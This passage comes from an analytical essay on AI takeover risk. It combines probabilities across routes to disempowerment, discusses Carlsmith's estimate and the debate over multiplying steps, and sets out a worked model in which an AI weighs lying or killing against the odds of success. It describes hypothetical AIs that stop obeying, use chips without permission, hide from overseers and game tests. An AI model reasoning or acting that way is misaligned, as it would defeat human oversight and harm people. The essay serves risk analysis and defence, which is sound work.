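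Carlsmith, a philosopher, also describes how people could lose control without cooperation among AIs. One company's AI stops obeying, people turn to another company's AI for help, and that one stops obeying too, for its own reasons. This is less likely if the two companies train their models very differently.

All the routes require computing power, but the AIs get it in different ways. A hidden population has to rent or steal it, and agents inside an AI company use the company's chips without permission. AIs that a society depends on get their chips from owners who want the AIs to keep running. Better protection against theft would hinder the hidden population but do nothing about society's dependence on AIs.

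AIs also need enough time to act between the first sign of trouble and an effective response. The attack on Hugging Face spread within hours, while a robot industry would take years to build. AIs on a slow route have to stay hidden throughout, or look useful to the people who could stop them.

Misaligned AI needs human help until machines can run power stations and chip factories, and people can't easily withhold that help when they don't know whom they are working for.

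Finally, disempowerment requires a source of lasting power, either force that people can't overcome or systems that people can't do without. Every route must meet this condition, because it follows from the meaning of disempowerment. The other conditions have exceptions. For example, a single AI in the right position might not need partners, and AIs that ran a fully automated economy would not need human workers.

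### What six routes add up to

Suppose there are six routes, each with a 5% chance of ending in disempowerment within some period. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Now suppose that every route requires the same condition, such as armies that have automated most of their weapons, and that this condition has a 20% chance of coming about. If it does, each route has a 25% chance of success, independently of the others. Each route's overall chance is still 20% × 25%, or 5%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

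0.20 × (1 − 0.75⁶) ≈ 16%.

If six routes each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 5% and 30%, depending on how the routes are related. It is 5% if they always succeed or fail together, and 30% if no two can both succeed.

The difference grows with the number of routes:

| Number of routes at 5% each | Independent | One shared condition (20%) | Succeed or fail together |
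|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 16% | 5% |
| 12 | 46% | 19% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% | 5% |

With a shared condition, the total approaches 20% but can't exceed it. If C is a condition that every route needs, then

P(at least one succeeds) = P(C) × P(at least one succeeds, given C).

The last term is at most 1, so the total is at most P(C), however many routes anyone adds to the list.

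This limit applies only if every route needs the condition. If a seventh route doesn't need automated armies and has its own independent 5% chance, the total rises from about 16% to 21%, above the supposed limit. Gradual dependence is a similar exception to the view that AIs must conspire to be dangerous, because it doesn't require a conspiracy.

Shared conditions also affect what people can learn from failed attempts. Suppose AIs try three of the six routes and fail each time. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of the other three would succeed stays at 14%. If all six need the shared condition, the failures are evidence that it doesn't hold. Its probability drops from 20% to about 9.5%, and the combined chance of the three remaining routes drops from 12% to 5.5%. The risk would rise again if the condition became more likely over time, for example because armies kept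 automating.

### Multiplying steps and adding paths

Much of the disagreement about takeover is between people who multiply steps and people who add paths.

Steckler says that an AI would have to want to seize power, be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and face people careless enough to let it. He grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but thinks the "compounding unlikelihood" of getting past all of them makes the worst outcomes improbable.

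A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes a similar case but focuses more on the limits of intelligence. titotal argues that any plan to conquer the world would include steps an AI couldn't work out in advance, just as nobody could reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their chats. The AI would have to experiment, which takes time and leaves traces. In this view, it would also have flaws, as all complicated software does, and they would be worst in tasks it had never practised, including world conquest. One reply is that companies will train AI in many of the relevant skills anyway, including strategy, computer security and running large organizations.

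titotal also expects failed attempts to make later ones harder. After an AI had killed a large number of people and lost, governments would watch other AIs much more closely and spend far more on safety. What matters then is whether defences improve faster than AI does. Critics reply that people will go on building more capable AI after each failure, so surviving one attempt says little about the next. The events of 2026 support both sides a little, since AI companies did pause some of their work after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had another incident in September.

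Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, applies the multiplication to survival instead of disaster. In his view, disaster is the default and survival requires many things to go right. World conditions have to allow a safe way to use advanced AI, and at least one leading developer must have time to find it. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the developer's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

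Soares's argument has the same weakness as Steckler's, in the opposite direction. If survival has three requirements, each with a hypothetical 40% chance of being met, multiplying them gives a 6% chance of survival. But if a competent society would meet all three and an incompetent one none, the chance is 40%. Soares acknowledges that the requirements are correlated, which makes survival more likely than the product suggests. He remains pessimistic because he doubts humanity's competence, and cites the American government's early handling of Covid-19.

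Soares's many paths to ruin are also of limited use to the argument about human-level AI. His list is mostly about whether people will make AI safe, and it assumes that an unsafe AI would win. A critic objected that this assumption should be a separate premise. The reply was that human intelligence is poor and AI will soon be far better, which is an argument about superintelligence. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also describes its case as having many independent supports, but these are advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, that could each let AI quickly outperform humans, rather than different ways for a human-level AI to take over.

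#### The error open to each side

People who multiply the probabilities of steps may forget that one event can remove several obstacles. Three obstacles to capturing an army might be human crews, slow purchasing and careful testing. If each has about a 20% chance of disappearing, multiplying gives a 0.8% chance that all three disappear, but this assumes that they disappear independently.

But Steckler himself expects a major war to lower most of the barriers to military AI. Suppose the chance of such a war is 30%, and that each obstacle has a 60% chance of disappearing in a war and a 3% chance otherwise. Each obstacle still has about a 20% chance of disappearing overall, but the chance that all three disappear is now about 6.5%, eight times what it would be if they were independent.

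The estimate can also depend on how many steps the story is split into. Someone reluctant to put any step above 90% will get at most 59% with five steps and 12% with twenty, even if the story is the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A step may also have a substitute. An AI that can't build weapons might get a government to lend it some, so the outcome can happen even if a step in the story is false.

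People who add paths may mistakenly treat them as independent when they all need the same thing, or count variations on one path several times, as with the combinations in Sotala's table. They may also forget that each path is itself a chain of steps.

Both sides go wrong when they wrongly assume independence. Multiplying the separate probabilities of a route's steps makes a takeover look too unlikely if the steps tend to happen together, while combining routes as if they were independent makes it look too likely if the routes tend to succeed or fail together. A good estimate needs to multiply along each route, combine the results across routes, and include a judgement about what the steps and routes have in common.

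### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, attempts an estimate of this kind. The estimate concerns AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Such AI exceeds human level, but it need not be superintelligent at everything.

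Each probability assumes that all the earlier statements are true:

| Statement about the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
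| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he said that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The probabilities can be multiplied because each one assumes the earlier premises are true. This is hard to imagine properly, and Carlsmith warned that people may fail to do so. He also warned that the number of premises may affect the total. He considered the product a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and he thought of adding a percentage point or two. A version with only three premises also came to about 5%, but this isn't independent confirmation because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent.

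The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were unusually worried about it. (He has since moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.)

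AI has also improved a great deal since 2021. Anyone who is now certain that people can build such AI and have strong reasons to do so can replace the 65% and the 80% with 100% each. The product then rises to 9.9%, even if Carlsmith's views about safety and takeover stay the same.

Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment comes closest to answering whether AI could succeed if it tried. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Even then, he thinks it more likely than not that people would prevent disempowerment. He doesn't divide the 40% among hacking, weapons and other routes, so the figure can't be used to tell how many routes there are or how closely they are connected.

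### How the number of routes affects motive

The number of routes may also influence whether an AI tries to take over in the first place. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) says that a rational AI's decision depends on five things:

- how satisfied it would be with the best alternative to a takeover
- how much it values what a successful takeover would bring
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
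- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it wants to avoid the consequences of failing

Shulman's rule about when an AI would attack already contains everything on this list except the objections. These make the choice of route important. In another example with invented numbers, an AI values a successful takeover at 100, failure at −20 and continued cooperation at 40. It has one available route, with a 60% chance of success, but the route involves killing people. The AI dislikes this so much that success would be worth 50 less. Attacking is therefore worth

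0.6 × (100 − 50) + 0.4 × (−20) = 22,

and the AI does better to cooperate.

Then the AI discovers a route that has the same 60% chance but involves only some lying, which costs it 10 instead of 50. Attacking is now worth

0.6 × (100 − 10) + 0.4 × (−20) = 46,

so it attacks. The new route is no more likely to work, but it avoids the AI's main objection.

An AI with a hundred easy routes would probably find one it was willing to take, and it would hardly need to consider failure. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about superintelligence relies heavily on the assumption that takeover would be this easy. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Takeover would look much less attractive if it carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip.

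Human-level AI would be in a weaker position, because its routes are fewer, slower and riskier. It might also not want what it would win, which Carlsmith compares to a kingdom that can be captured only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI that had to wreck the economy to defeat humanity would have a similar reason to hold back.

How far this reduces the danger depends on what an AI could get by cooperating. One commenter on the framework thinks AIs could sell their work, become rich legally and buy most of what they wanted, while a war would be wasteful and other AIs might fight on the opposite side. Another expects misaligned AIs to place almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because their aims would have so little in common with ours. If that is right, they might attack even with poor odds of success.

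An AI can also become dangerous without deciding to take over the world. Carlsmith notes that AIs might at first seek only a little more freedom, money or security, and the July agents were mainly trying to pass a test. The relevant routes for such goals are the small ones in the upper part of the table, which are already fairly easy. Even an AI that objected to killing might be willing to use a server without permission.

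### Guarding what the routes share

In the example with six routes and a shared condition, the total risk is about 16%. Closing one route lowers it to 15%, because the other five remain. Closing three lowers it to 12%. Halving the probability of the shared condition lowers the total risk to 8%, with all six routes still open.

Armies that keep people in charge of switching on weapons guard against a direct takeover and also make it harder for a revolt or a captured AI company to use force. Data-centre companies that check what their chips are doing may find hidden agents as well as rogue copies on rented servers. Faster detection helps against any route that relies on secrecy, but less against a change that people can see and welcome.

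Such measures can also affect motive. In the example of the AI that objects to killing, blocking the route that involves only lying would reduce the value of attacking from 46 to 22, and the AI would go back to cooperating. Carlsmith compares this to ordinary crime, which societies reduce both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. A developer can likewise restrict what an AI can do and train it to dislike deception, and neither measure has to work perfectly if the two work together.

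People can support some of these precautions without believing that AI could take over. Steckler recommends that people who worry about AI focus on the harm that poorly controlled systems can already do in military settings. He thinks many of the solutions would also reduce the more extreme risks, and that officials who dismiss stories about AI overthrowing governments would accept them more readily.

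One difficulty with relying on shared conditions is that people may be wrong about which ones are necessary. Someone who guarded only against conspiracies among AIs, for example, would overlook gradual dependence. Closing individual routes is therefore still useful as a second line of defence.

A measure that weakens one route can also strengthen another. According to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), some dangers are a reason to restrict the best models to governments and trusted companies, but the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread AI more widely and make its use more transparent. For example, restricting open models would leave fewer systems for a rogue population to run on, but it would also make governments more dependent on a few AI companies, a dependence that Cotra's hidden agents would need.
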